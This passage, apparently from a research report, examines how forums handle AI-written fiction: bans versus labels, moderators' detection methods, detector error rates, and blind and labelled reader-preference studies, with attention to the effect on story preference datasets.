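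When a site labels a story, its text and votes remain available, so researchers can exclude it or compare its score with those of other stories. They have to allow for any effect the label had on votes. Once moderators delete a story, researchers can't study it unless someone saved a copy. Deletion also doesn't remove stories from existing datasets, so a dataset collected an hour after posting may contain stories that moderators removed the next day.

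Labels depend on authors' honesty, and authors have reasons not to use them. In the Scribble Hub thread, one member argued that nobody "in their right mind" would choose a label that invited attacks from people hunting for AI users. The same member said Royal Road's tags had only given writers another excuse to attack each other.

When the EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, relied on authors to disclose AI use, some added notices although they hadn't used AI or had used it only for research. Others posted low-effort AI text under a notice claiming that they had edited it substantially. In July 2026 the site announced a trial of automatic labels based on a detector's score. The forum isn't a fiction site, but the same errors would matter in a story dataset, because unnecessary labels would cause researchers to discard human writing and missing ones would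 leave AI writing in.

Labels on other fiction sites are little help in filtering preference data from r/WritingPrompts. Royal Road and Scribble Hub publish long serials, and their authors aren't answering a shared prompt. The number of machine-written stories in r/WritingPrompts preference pairs therefore depends mainly on how many the subreddit's ban deters and how many its moderators remove.

### The case for bans

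The r/WritingPrompts moderator argued mainly that the forum exists to let writers practise. A person who pastes a prompt into ChatGPT and posts the result hasn't practised, however good the story is. Six of the moderators Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed made similar points about communities devoted to learning a skill. Better models don't weaken this argument, and may strengthen it by making it more tempting to skip the work.

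Nine of the 15 moderators also objected that AI posts fell below their community's standards, complaining of dull prose and factual mistakes. This was a reasonable objection to the models of 2023, but it has weakened as models have improved and readers have voted for work like the AlphaPolis prizewinner.

People can object to how little effort AI posts take, whatever their quality. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a video game forum, described such posts as low-effort content that can discourage people from posting their own work. A writer who spends an evening on a story may also be discouraged by finding ten others that each took a minute to generate.

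Ten of the moderators said that their communities existed to share posts made by people. One from r/explainlikeimfive, where members explain difficult subjects simply, pointed out that anyone who just wants an answer already has Google and Wikipedia. Similarly, anyone who wants a machine-written story can ask a chatbot for one. A forum can add contact with another person, but a reader who leaves a long comment on a story may not get that contact if the poster used a chatbot without disclosing it.

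Other supporters of bans object to how companies built the models. The member who proposed the Sufficient Velocity ban said that developers had trained the models on plagiarized material. A moderator of a creative subreddit told Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman that developers had exploited artists and authors without credit or payment, and that the moderators had a duty to support those people. But an organization can object to the training without banning the output. OTW argued to the US Copyright Office that people should be able to keep their work out of training data, while AO3 continued to host AI-generated fanworks.

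It is hard to say how many communities share the ethical objection. Only 3% of the rules in *AI Rules?* gave an ethical reason, while 13% mentioned low quality and 11% low effort. At least four in ten gave no reason, so the figure for ethics may be low partly because the rules are short.

Worldbuilding Stack Exchange gave moderators' workload as one of its reasons for a ban. An r/AskHistorians moderator explained that a person can generate a long answer in seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it to judge it. A ban doesn't remove that work and may add to it, because moderators also have to decide whether AI wrote each suspicious post. It reduces their workload only if it deters enough people from posting AI-written text.

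There is some evidence that rules reduce AI posts. Seven of the interviewed moderators said that AI posts had become less common after their communities introduced rules. Nobody checked this independently, and the moderators may have been missing more of the posts. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator thought that rules might stop some ordinary users but not bots, which don't read them.

### The case against bans

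The most common objection to bans is that nobody can enforce them reliably. Royal Road abandoned its ban for this reason, and fans who defended AO3's position argued that a ban would inevitably catch legitimate work. Several Sufficient Velocity members who strongly disliked AI also opposed a ban there. One wished nobody had invented the technology, but expected a ban to hurt writers whose style merely resembled a model's and preferred labels.

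Labels have the same weakness, because a site that can't identify machine-written stories can't identify missing labels either. r/CryptoCurrency, a forum about digital currencies, started with a disclosure rule in late 2022 and early 2023. A moderator told Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman that many people used AI without saying so and that quality fell, so the community chose a ban. Royal Road went the other way, from a ban to labels, also because people broke the first rule and the site couldn't stop them. Wrong suspicions can do more harm under a ban, where someone could lose their story or their account, than under a label rule, where they might get an unwanted tag.

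A ban can also be worth having without much enforcement. In *Clarification re*, an update to a petition for a ban on AO3, iskendaris kebab (2023) asked for new terms that prohibited AI works but opposed both automatic detection and a tool for reporting suspected stories. The petitioners feared that people would use reports to harass writers. Such a ban would work only on people willing to follow it. It might reduce the number of machine-written stories in a dataset, but it would not mark the ones that remained.

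Bans can drive away people a community would like to keep. One Sufficient Velocity writer said they had used AI assistance for six or seven years and would have to leave if the forum banned it. Another member, whose AI-assisted story had helped set off the debate, apologized and stopped writing it. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman cite research from outside fiction, which found that a ban on generative AI at Stack Exchange, the network that includes the Worldbuilding site, reduced the number and quality of questions and answers. People use question-and-answer sites and story forums for different reasons, so the effect on fiction could be smaller or absent.

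Full bans are hardest to defend for people writing in a second language. An r/AskHistorians moderator gave the example of an expert on German history who writes an answer in German and has ChatGPT translate it. The ideas and research are the expert's own, and the moderator considered this a perfectly good use of the tool. The case is less clear in fiction, because a story's wording is a large part of what readers judge. Royal Road requires no label for an AI-translated novel if a person who knows the language checks and edits it. This is a poor rule for preference data, because the unlabelled story may consist largely of sentences a model generated.

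Critics of bans also argue that opposing AI writing is ableist, or prejudiced against disabled people. Ad Astra, a science fiction site, rejects this claim. The claim is stronger against a blanket ban, like the one the r/WritingPrompts moderator described, than against a ban only on generated stories. A writer who can't type for long might dictate a story and use a model to tidy up the transcript, which a blanket ban would forbid but the narrower ban could allow.

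Any narrower ban has to set a limit on AI assistance, and sites disagree even about the same product. *Policy Update AI Editing Update*, from the writers' forum Writers Sanctum, accepts Grammarly's normal checks but counts its rewriting options as AI. Royal Road lets authors use Grammarly without a label, including its generative AI feature, Grammarly Go, because it considers the author's voice to be preserved. Large platforms also define AI-generated content differently. Gao and colleagues found that TikTok's definition includes anything that AI modified, while the art site Pixiv's covers only work in which AI did all or most of the production.

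A full ban appeals to moderators partly because it avoids arguments over how much of a story a model wrote. But it treats a writer who asked a model to fix one awkward sentence the same as someone who generated the whole story. If only the first writer admits to using a model, the forum may remove that writer's story while leaving the generated one up.

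## How moderators find machine-written stories

Moderators can enforce a ban only on stories that somebody suspects. In the summer of 2023, the fifteen moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed were still finding machine-written posts largely by hand. They described a process that starts with a suspicion and can end in a ban. The study names only broad categories of evidence, to avoid helping people evade detection.

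### From a report to a decision

If a 900-word story appears on a prompt forum six minutes after the prompt, a reader may be the first to suspect it. Seven of the fifteen moderators shared the work of detection with their members, and one from r/news called users "the first line of defense". Four relied on tools such as AutoModerator, Reddit's programmable bot, which checks every new post against patterns written by moderators and so finds only what they already know to look for. A story that no reader reports and no pattern matches will probably stay up without anyone examining it.

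Once someone raises a suspicion, a moderator reads the story. Twelve of the interviewees looked for telltale wording or forms. One from r/Eldenring noticed posts that kept repeating the same point. Four compared a post with their community's usual style. Four looked for factual errors, such as an r/museum post about a sixteenth-century painter nobody had heard of. Checking facts is little help with fiction, where invented details aren't errors, so fiction moderators depend more on the prose, which changes with every new model.

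Six moderators also checked the poster's account. One from r/changemyview, a debating forum, found that suspicious posts often read very differently from the same person's replies to other members. On a story forum, the person's earlier stories are a better comparison, because few people write fiction the way they write comments. Account age and posting history can also point to an ordinary spam bot.

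On a prompt forum, another clue is how soon a story appears after its prompt. Posting a 900-word story within six minutes would mean writing at least 150 words a minute, faster than most people can type. One fast reply is weak evidence, because the author may have adapted an old story to the new prompt, but several from the same author in an hour would be hard to explain that way.

Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into a detector, though they knew such tools were unreliable. The r/WritingPrompts moderator tested a bot that would run detectors on every new post, but never deployed it. One detector did badly on texts of around 100 words and flagged every poem, which made it a poor fit for a forum that accepts 100-word stories and 30-word poems.

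The moderator then has to decide whether to remove the story, ban its author or wait. The r/changemyview moderators always tried to talk to the user before relying on a detector's result. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said they might watch someone for a while to avoid banning a person who hadn't used ChatGPT. Waiting protects honest writers, but readers keep voting on machine-written stories in the meantime.

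A banned writer may be able to appeal. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes the policy at r/AskHistorians, where she is a moderator. It allows some uses of AI and includes an appeals process, which is needed because the moderators have sometimes banned real people they took for bots.

On a fiction forum, a writer could support an appeal with drafts or with stories written before ChatGPT was released. If the detector flags the old stories too, its result for the new one is weak evidence that AI wrote it.

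Most interviewees trusted their own methods, although the r/news moderator thought they must be missing a lot. They had few ways to check, because an undetected machine-written story looks like any other story and a wrongly banned writer may leave without appealing.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and machine-written text tends to stay closer to the likely words than human writing does. Fast-DetectGPT, which Guangsheng Bao and colleagues published in 2024, compares the words in a text with the alternatives the model would have expected in the same places:

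score = (log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

For example, suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three possible next words. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and their probability-weighted average is −0.90. The most likely word is therefore 0.39 above the average, and the least likely is 1.40 below it. The detector adds up these differences for the words used in the whole text, divides the total by the standard deviation and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

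The same habit is much easier to see in a longer story because the total grows faster than the standard deviation. If every word offered the same three-way choice, the standard deviation would be about 5.6 for 100 words and 11.2 for 400. A writer whose words averaged 0.1 above expectation would score 10 / 5.6, or 1.8, on the short text and 40 / 11.2, or 3.6, on the long one.

This method can mistake human writing for machine writing because people can write predictably too, especially in a plain style or a second language. Lloyd and colleagues cite research that found some detectors biased against non-native English writers.

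Other detectors are trained classifiers. Developers train a model on many texts labelled as human or machine-written until it can tell them apart. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, while GPTZero relies on predictability, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested all three in June 2026. Pangram says it reduces false positives through "hard-negative mining", in which developers search for human-written texts that the classifier mistakes for machine-written ones and retrain it with those texts included.

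In a test on short fiction, a trained classifier far outperformed a statistical detector. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) measured detectors by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on human-written and machine-written stories and reaches 100% when every label is right. The classifier, trained on other stories from the same collection, scored 99.9%. Binoculars, the statistical detector, scored 55.9%. The test set had five machine-written stories for every human one, so labeling every story machine-written would have scored about 45%.

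The trained classifier had an advantage because its training stories came from the same five language models as the test stories. A forum also receives stories from models that were not used to train a classifier.

### Error rates in independent tests

Two independent tests report separate results for fiction. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a University of Chicago study, used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and matching passages from each of four language models. The human passages included 1,000 excerpts from old novels, averaging 967 words. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words. Its fiction sample had 165 passages by published authors from before 2022 and 99 that models wrote from brief prompts.

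| Detector | Human fiction flagged, Jabarian and Imas | Machine fiction missed, Jabarian and Imas | Human fiction flagged, Epoch AI | Machine fiction missed, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTZero | 0.45% | 0–3.2%, depending on the model | 0% | 1% |
| Originality.ai | 0.25% | 0–0.6% | 10% | 1% |
| RoBERTa, a free classifier trained on GPT-2 text | 53% | 3–22% | not tested | not tested |

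The choice of detector clearly matters. A volunteer who used the free classifier would have flagged more than half of the human-written novel excerpts.

The Chicago figures show each detector at its best because Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated the human and machine texts in their own sample. A moderator can't do that for a story of unknown origin. Epoch AI used the default settings, as most moderators would.

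The different texts or the newer version of the detector are the more likely reasons Originality.ai did so much worse on human fiction in the Epoch test. The thresholds don't explain it, because the detector's threshold for novels in the Chicago study was only 0.0032 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher one would have flagged even fewer human passages. Epoch's result is also consistent with Originality.ai's own 2024 study, which flagged many of r/nosleep's all-time top posts.

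Epoch also tested the detectors on text in which models departed from their usual style. The detectors missed more of this text overall, but no more than 5% of the fiction.

Pangram made no errors on either set of human-written fiction, but its false positive rate could still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 1.8% of human-written passages would have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 165 independent ones. Epoch's passages weren't fully independent because it took five from each author, so they are weaker evidence of a low rate.

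A larger test comes from the discussion forum LessWrong, which uses Pangram to enforce its AI policy. *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026) describes a search for false positives in 1,226 passages from before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to trigger the detector. Pangram flagged none of them, so a false positive rate above about 0.25% is unlikely for writing of that kind, though LessWrong mostly publishes essays rather than fiction.

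Experienced readers can also be good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts were almost always right. One researcher quoted in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* said such experts seem to be people who use AI models often. Another warned that studies don't show that people are good at this in all conditions. A moderator who uses chatbots regularly may be a good judge, but Lloyd and colleagues thought researchers still needed to test moderators' methods in practice.

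### Checking stories automatically

Even a very accurate detector can't catch stories that nobody checks, so some communities have started to automate the checks. *How to Detect AI on Reddit* (Roitman, 2026), a post on Pangram's blog, lists r/HFY among the subreddits that have partnered with the company to help automate AI detection. The post doesn't specify whether the software removes stories or only alerts moderators, what result counts as a violation, or when the partnership began. The r/HFY moderators don't appear to have published their own account.

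LessWrong pays particular attention to new users' first submissions. Ruby sampled 80 posts by new users and 80 by established ones for each year. Pangram flagged 74% of the new users' posts from 2026 and 6% of the established users'. In 2024 the figures were 16% and 3%. If story forums have a similar pattern, moderators could find much of the machine-written fiction by checking newcomers first. But honest newcomers would then face the most scrutiny and have no earlier work on the forum to point to.

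In *Reminder of AI and chatbot policy on the forum*, the moderators of the forum for OpenStreetMap, a mapping project, said they would use the detector Pangram as their standard and could delete AI-generated posts without warning.

Reddit's Rules Hub could also check every new story, though it isn't built to recognise machine writing. According to Android Authority, moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on. A story forum could test an AI ban on its stories from 2019 to learn the tool's false positive rate before removing anyone's work.

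### Evidence from plot and structure

Wording is easy to change, so Russell and colleagues asked whether the way a story is built also reveals a machine author. They took 10,272 human-written short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books, and had a language model write a prompt that could have produced each one. Five other models then wrote stories from these prompts, refusing a few and producing 51,336 stories. The human and machine stories together averaged about 4,750 words each.

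Russell and colleagues then turned each story into data. A language model summarised a sample of 600 stories under headings such as plot, time and character, compared the versions written from the same prompt, and proposed questions that might tell them apart. Removing duplicates left 304 questions with fixed answers, such as how often a story jumps in time. Another model answered the questions for every story, and they trained a classifier on the answers.

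To test how well the classifier worked on structure alone, they left out 47 questions related to style. It still reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%, compared with 96.0% with all 304 questions. With only 30 of the structural questions, it reached 84.8%.

The machine-written stories were more explicit and had simpler plots. The narrator stated the theme outright in 77% of them, compared with 52% of the human stories, and 79% had no subplots, compared with 57%. They also conveyed emotion through bodily sensations much more often (81% compared with 38%). For example, a frightened character's chest would tighten, where a human writer might just say the character was afraid. The human stories jumped around in time more and were more likely to address the reader.

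None of these signs is enough by itself to identify a story as machine-written. By the study's figures, if 20% of a forum's stories are machine-written, a story whose narrator states the theme has only a 27% chance of being one of them. The classifier works because it combines hundreds of weak signs, which a moderator reading one story can't easily do.

The results may also carry over poorly to Reddit. The human stories came from published anthologies and included work by Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates. An amateur writing 600 words for r/WritingPrompts has little room for subplots and may well end on a moral. Some of the difference between human and machine stories could therefore be a difference between professional authors and everyone else. Before using the method to ban anyone, moderators would also need its false positive rate on forum stories, which a macro-F1 score doesn't provide.

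People who checked 240 of the model's answers mostly agreed with them. However, *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cautions that the questions on perspective don't fully capture who tells a story and whose point of view it follows. In 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, Jenna Russell said she hopes to move towards separating human ideas from AI-generated ones. The article disclosed that she is an intern at Pangram.

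Structure may be most useful for identifying machine-written stories that someone has edited. When Russell and colleagues removed clichés and overwritten passages from 278 machine-written stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But if a person invents the plot and a model writes every sentence, the structure may look human.

### False accusations and partly machine-written stories

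Both readers and moderators sometimes mistake human writers for AI. Gilbert reports that members of r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other of being bots or using AI, and that the targets are often real people with expertise. One was a famous historian who had taken part in the forum for years. People learning English and people with disabilities are often accused too. The moderators delete all public accusations, but Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after moderators wrongly flagged them.

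Writers on Substack, a newsletter platform, raised similar fears when it added Pangram's detector in the summer of 2026. One of them, a ghostwriter, said in a video quoted by 404 Media that a single false accusation could do almost irreversible damage to a writer's reputation. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes another who described the feature as "guilty until proven human". The test results suggest that Pangram rarely makes such mistakes, but that is little comfort to a writer who is wrongly flagged.

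Regular contributors are more likely than occasional ones to be falsely flagged at least once. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.5% and its errors are independent, someone who posts 100 human-written stories has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 1%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one story may also flag others in the same writer's style, so a few people could receive most of the false flags.

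Jabarian and Imas suggest choosing an acceptable false positive rate first, then setting the detector's threshold to stay below it. In their test, Pangram was the only detector that could meet a 0.5% limit and still catch machine-written text reliably.

Even if a detector has a low error rate, moderators still have to decide what to do about a story that a person drafted and a model revised. *I Got Banned for Writing My Own Story*, a personal blog post, describes a writer who drafted a reflection and then asked an AI to tighten its structure and challenge weak arguments. A subreddit moderator ran the reflection through a detector and banned the writer, although the guidelines had no rule on AI-assisted writing. This is only the writer's account, but the detector may have correctly detected that a model had shaped the text. On this account, the moderator's mistake was to treat the score as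 proof that the writer had broken a rule.

A score for the finished text can't show who had the ideas or wrote the first draft. Jabarian and Imas point out that a model may have written a whole text, rephrased a non-native speaker's draft or only corrected the grammar, and that institutions may want to treat these cases differently. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "Mixed", but Epoch AI's test contained no mixed passages, so it didn't measure how well the two detectors recognise them. Russell and colleagues note that detecting AI edits within human writing remains harder than detecting fully machine-written text.

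### What remains after moderation

The effect of moderation on a forum depends on how many stories of each kind stay up. Let p be the share of submitted stories that are machine-written, a the probability that a machine-written story stays up, and h the probability that a human-written one does. Then:

remaining share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)h)

If 200 of 1,000 submitted stories are machine-written, and moderators leave up 30% of those and 90% of the human-written ones, then 60 machine-written and 720 human-written stories remain. The machine-written share falls from 20% to 7.7% (60 / 780). The moderators have also removed 80 human-written stories, more than a third of the 220 they took down.

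The table shows how the result changes with other values of a and h.

| Machine-written stories that stay up (a) | Human-written stories that stay up (h) | Remaining machine-written share | Human-written stories lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 7.7% | 80 |
| 30% | 99% | 7.0% | 8 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.7% | 80 |
| 20% | 60% | 7.7% | 320 |

The machine-written share of the remaining stories depends on the ratio of a to h, so stricter moderation doesn't necessarily lower it. In the last row, moderators remove more machine-written stories than in the first, but they also remove so many more human-written ones that the share stays the same.

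These values are illustrative, since the true ones for story forums are unknown, but they show why the first suspicion matters so much. If moderators check only half of the machine-written stories and a detector catches 98% of those, 51% of the machine-written stories stay up. If no human-written stories were removed, machine-written ones would make up 11.3% of what remains. Running the same detector on every story would leave only 2% of the machine-written ones, reducing their share to about 0.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would also remove about four of the 800 human-written stories.

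Moderation also tends to leave up the machine-written stories that are hardest to recognise. Suppose that 100 of the original 200 are obvious and 100 are subtle, and that moderators remove 90 of the obvious ones and 50 of the subtle ones. The total left is still 60, but 50 of them are now subtle. When moderators remove human-written stories by mistake, they will tend to remove the ones that look most like a machine's.

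This makes the remaining machine-written stories harder to count. Suppose a researcher runs a detector with no false positives on the 780 stories and assumes that it catches 80% of machine-written ones, as it did in an ordinary test. If it catches only 40% of the ones moderators missed, it will flag 24 stories, and the corrected estimate will be 3.8%, half the true share of 7.7%. The problem is worst when the researcher uses the same detector as the moderators. If r/HFY removes every story that Pangram flags, running Pangram on the rest will find almost nothing, however many machine-written stories it missed the first time.

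## How readers vote on machine-written stories

If moderators leave a machine-written story up, the forum's readers can still vote on it. If they dislike it, it will get a low score and mostly lose when researchers pair it with human-written stories. If they like it, or can't tell the difference, their votes won't stop it from being labeled as the preferred story. Most of the evidence suggests that votes are a poor filter, because people who don't know who wrote a text tend to like machine writing about as much as human writing, or slightly more. Trained readers have been more critical. None of this evidence comes from votes on a fiction forum.

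### Votes on Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compares the scores of human-written and machine-written text in 51 large subreddits from January 2022 to December 2024. The subreddits cover news, advice, debate, identity and casual conversation. They include r/writing, where members discuss the craft of writing rather than share stories.

The researchers searched for machine-written text by running Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is, on 9.0 million comments and 2.1 million submissions (the posts that start a thread). Every text had at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words. They counted a text as machine-written only if the detector gave a probability of at least 99%. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimated share of machine-written text.

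The researchers compared scores only within the same subreddit and month, since a high score in one subreddit may be ordinary in another. For each comparison, they used a Mann-Whitney test on the comments the detector had flagged and a random sample of the same number of unflagged ones. The test ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They repeated this with 1,000 random samples and accepted a difference only if more than half of the tests showed one.

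They measured the size of each difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every machine-written comment with every human-written one:

delta = share of comparisons the machine-written comment wins − share it loses

A delta of 0.28, for example, means that the machine-written comment wins 64% of comparisons if there are no ties.

The data were sufficient for 102 comparisons of comments. The scores did not clearly differ in 76 of them, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of the other 26. Chance alone would have produced about five differences at most, in both directions.

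La Cava and colleagues compared submissions by quarter and again mostly found no difference in scores. Where scores differed, the machine-written submissions more often scored lower. The table shows the paper's breakdown by subreddit, which accounts for 24 of the 26 differences in comments.

| Subreddit | Type of post | Periods with a clear difference | Average delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/relationship_advice | comments | 10 months | +0.28 |
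| r/teenagers | comments | 7 months | +0.20 |
| r/technology | comments | 3 months | +0.27 |
| r/politics | comments | 2 months | +0.30 |
| r/explainlikeimfive | comments | 1 month | +0.17 |
| r/worldnews | comments | 1 month | −0.28 |
| r/AITAH | submissions | 4 quarters | +0.15 |
| r/CryptoCurrency | submissions | 4 quarters | −0.29 |
| r/offmychest | submissions | 2 quarters | +0.24 |
| r/writing | submissions | 2 quarters | −0.25 |
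| r/tifu | submissions | 1 quarter | −0.26 |
| r/changemyview | submissions | 1 quarter | −0.21 |

Of these subreddits, r/AITAH, r/offmychest and r/tifu are the closest to a story forum, because people there tell stories about their own lives that readers can't check. In these three, machine-written submissions scored higher than human-written ones in six of the seven quarters with a clear difference. This is only weak evidence about r/nosleep, because readers of a personal confession may be voting on the poster's behaviour rather than the writing.

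Even in the subreddits studied, higher scores don't prove that readers preferred machine writing. The flagged comments were longer, and readers may reward length. In the information-seeking subreddits, they averaged 335 words, compared with 264 for unflagged comments. Someone using a chatbot can also reply sooner, and early replies have an advantage whatever their quality. La Cava and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity.

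The r/teenagers result is especially doubtful because it includes months before ChatGPT's release. The early flagged comments were often unpunctuated and repetitive. The paper attributes them to older text generators, but teenagers also post repetitive nonsense, which a detector based on predictability could easily flag.

Because the threshold was so strict, many machine-written comments probably ended up in the human group. If voters treated them like the flagged ones, the real difference is somewhat larger than the measured one. But people may have edited the missed comments more heavily, or the comments may have come from better models, so voters may have treated them differently. The study is therefore mainly evidence about the most recognisable machine text.

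### Blind comparisons of fiction

Experiments can avoid the effects of timing and position by showing readers two texts side by side without saying who wrote them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three language models received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content.

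The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then made 10,920 judgments of pairs of human and machine excerpts. The writers never judged their own excerpts. The table shows how often each group thought the machine-written excerpt was better written.

| Machine-written excerpt from | Trained writers chose it | General readers chose it |
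|---|---|---|
| a model given instructions only | about 27% | about 57% |
| a model fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The paper reports the first row as odds ratios. These were converted to percentages using the method that reproduces the paper's own percentages for the second row.

Trained writers chose the human excerpt over the ordinary models' almost three times out of four, while general readers slightly preferred the machine's. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine's excerpts. Pangram's detector flagged 97% of the ordinary models' excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. A fine-tuned model's story could therefore evade a forum's detector and appeal to its most demanding readers. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author.

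General readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the ordinary models' excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. Their 57% is therefore a slight lean among widely differing opinions. If only a handful of these readers voted on a pair of stories, the result would be close to random.

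The human writers had to imitate someone else, which may have hidden their strengths. A 450-word excerpt also doesn't need much of a plot, though this matters less for r/WritingPrompts, where many stories are about that long. The models were old by late 2026, so the result for ordinary models may understate how well current ones would do.

A much larger but less careful test gave a similar result for general readers. In March 2026 the New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of passages, each pairing one by a person with one by AI, and asked readers which they preferred. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. But the AI model Claude had picked the human passages before writing its own versions, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) criticised some of its choices as not especially good. FlowingData (2026) noted that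 short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and said longer ones would probably favour human writers.

Earlier studies show the same split. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) list two in which average readers preferred machine writing, in one case to canonical authors such as Shakespeare, and two in which literary experts preferred professional writers. To find out why, Marco and colleagues combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and the ratings of 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two stories that person would rate higher.

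The readers fell into two broad groups. The first, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich language. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes developed, how the writing varied and how emotion rose and fell. A story with smooth, ornate sentences and a poorly developed theme could therefore do well with the first group and badly with the second.

This explanation is plausible, but the data can't fully separate differences between the readers from differences between the stories they read. Each dataset used one kind of reader, so the experts and non-experts judged different stories. The experts also compared machine stories with professional work, such as stories from the New Yorker, while most of the non-experts compared them with the work of average writers. Some of the apparent difference in taste may therefore come from the quality of the human-written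 stories.

Machine-written stories probably have an advantage in votes on a prompt forum. Anyone with an account can vote, so most voters are likely to be closer to the general readers than to the trained writers, and amateurs wrote most of the competing human stories. Regular members of r/WritingPrompts may be more demanding than people recruited for a survey, since many of them write, but these studies did not include them.

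### When readers know who wrote it

Telling people that a machine wrote a text can make them like it less. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4's versions of the same exercises. Queneau's 1947 book retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. Each person saw five pairs and chose the passage in each that better matched the intended style. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

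| Labels | How often people chose the GPT-4 passage |
|---|---|
| none | 55.3% |
| correct | 47.8% |
| swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be human | 61.5% |

The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points, enough to turn a slight preference for one writer into a slight preference for the other. Part of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI judges, not on people. In the original test, the AI judges had shown an even larger bias of 34.3 points.

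In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. They gave each of 254 people one of two stories by Claude, both about 200 words long. They told some readers that the author was human, told others that it was an AI and gave the rest no author. On a seven-point scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story, the averages were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences could easily have arisen by chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty.

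The labels did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. A typical estimate was 148 minutes for the supposed human author and 6 for the AI. People who thought a story had taken longer also enjoyed it more. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had an AI label, but those with very positive views of AI were not. A forum whose members mostly dislike AI could therefore mark down an AI-labelled story even if the general public wouldn't.

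Haverals and Martin put a human and a machine text side by side, which draws attention to the labels, while each of Todasco and Cesare's readers saw only one story. That may be why only Haverals and Martin found a clear effect. University of Michigan researchers also found that people judged AI-assisted creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable, even when the content was identical (*Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, 2026). Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test disclosure, so it is unclear whether readers would still prefer the fine-tuned models' writing if they knew where it came from.

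The blind results are the better guide to r/WritingPrompts because, under the ban there, readers usually see stories with no label and assume that a person wrote them. A comment accusing the author of using ChatGPT could act as a label, even on a human-written story. Even an official label may go unnoticed, since 43 of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author minutes earlier.

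### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Expert judges can also choose stories that a detector flags. The judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a free-to-enter award for unpublished fiction, don't know who wrote the stories. In May 2026 they named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, the Caribbean winner. They praised its language as "precise yet richly evocative", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

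Within days, readers on social media pointed out signs of machine writing, such as repeated sentences like "Not X, not Y, but Z". One of them ran the story through Pangram's detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Pangram then checked the prize's regional winners back to 2012. The detector flagged three of the five winners from 2026 and one from 2025, which later won the overall prize. It flagged none from earlier years.

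The writers who replied denied using AI. Sharon Aruparayil, whose story the detector classed as partly AI-generated, said it "has had only human hands and eyes on it", according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. Nazir said his story came from memories of his childhood in rural Trinidad and went through six or seven drafts. He often dictated to his phone, refining each line before moving on, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

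The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' assurances. In a May statement, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026), it said it did not use AI detectors because they were fallible and because putting unpublished work into one raised questions of consent and ownership. It would operate on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed.

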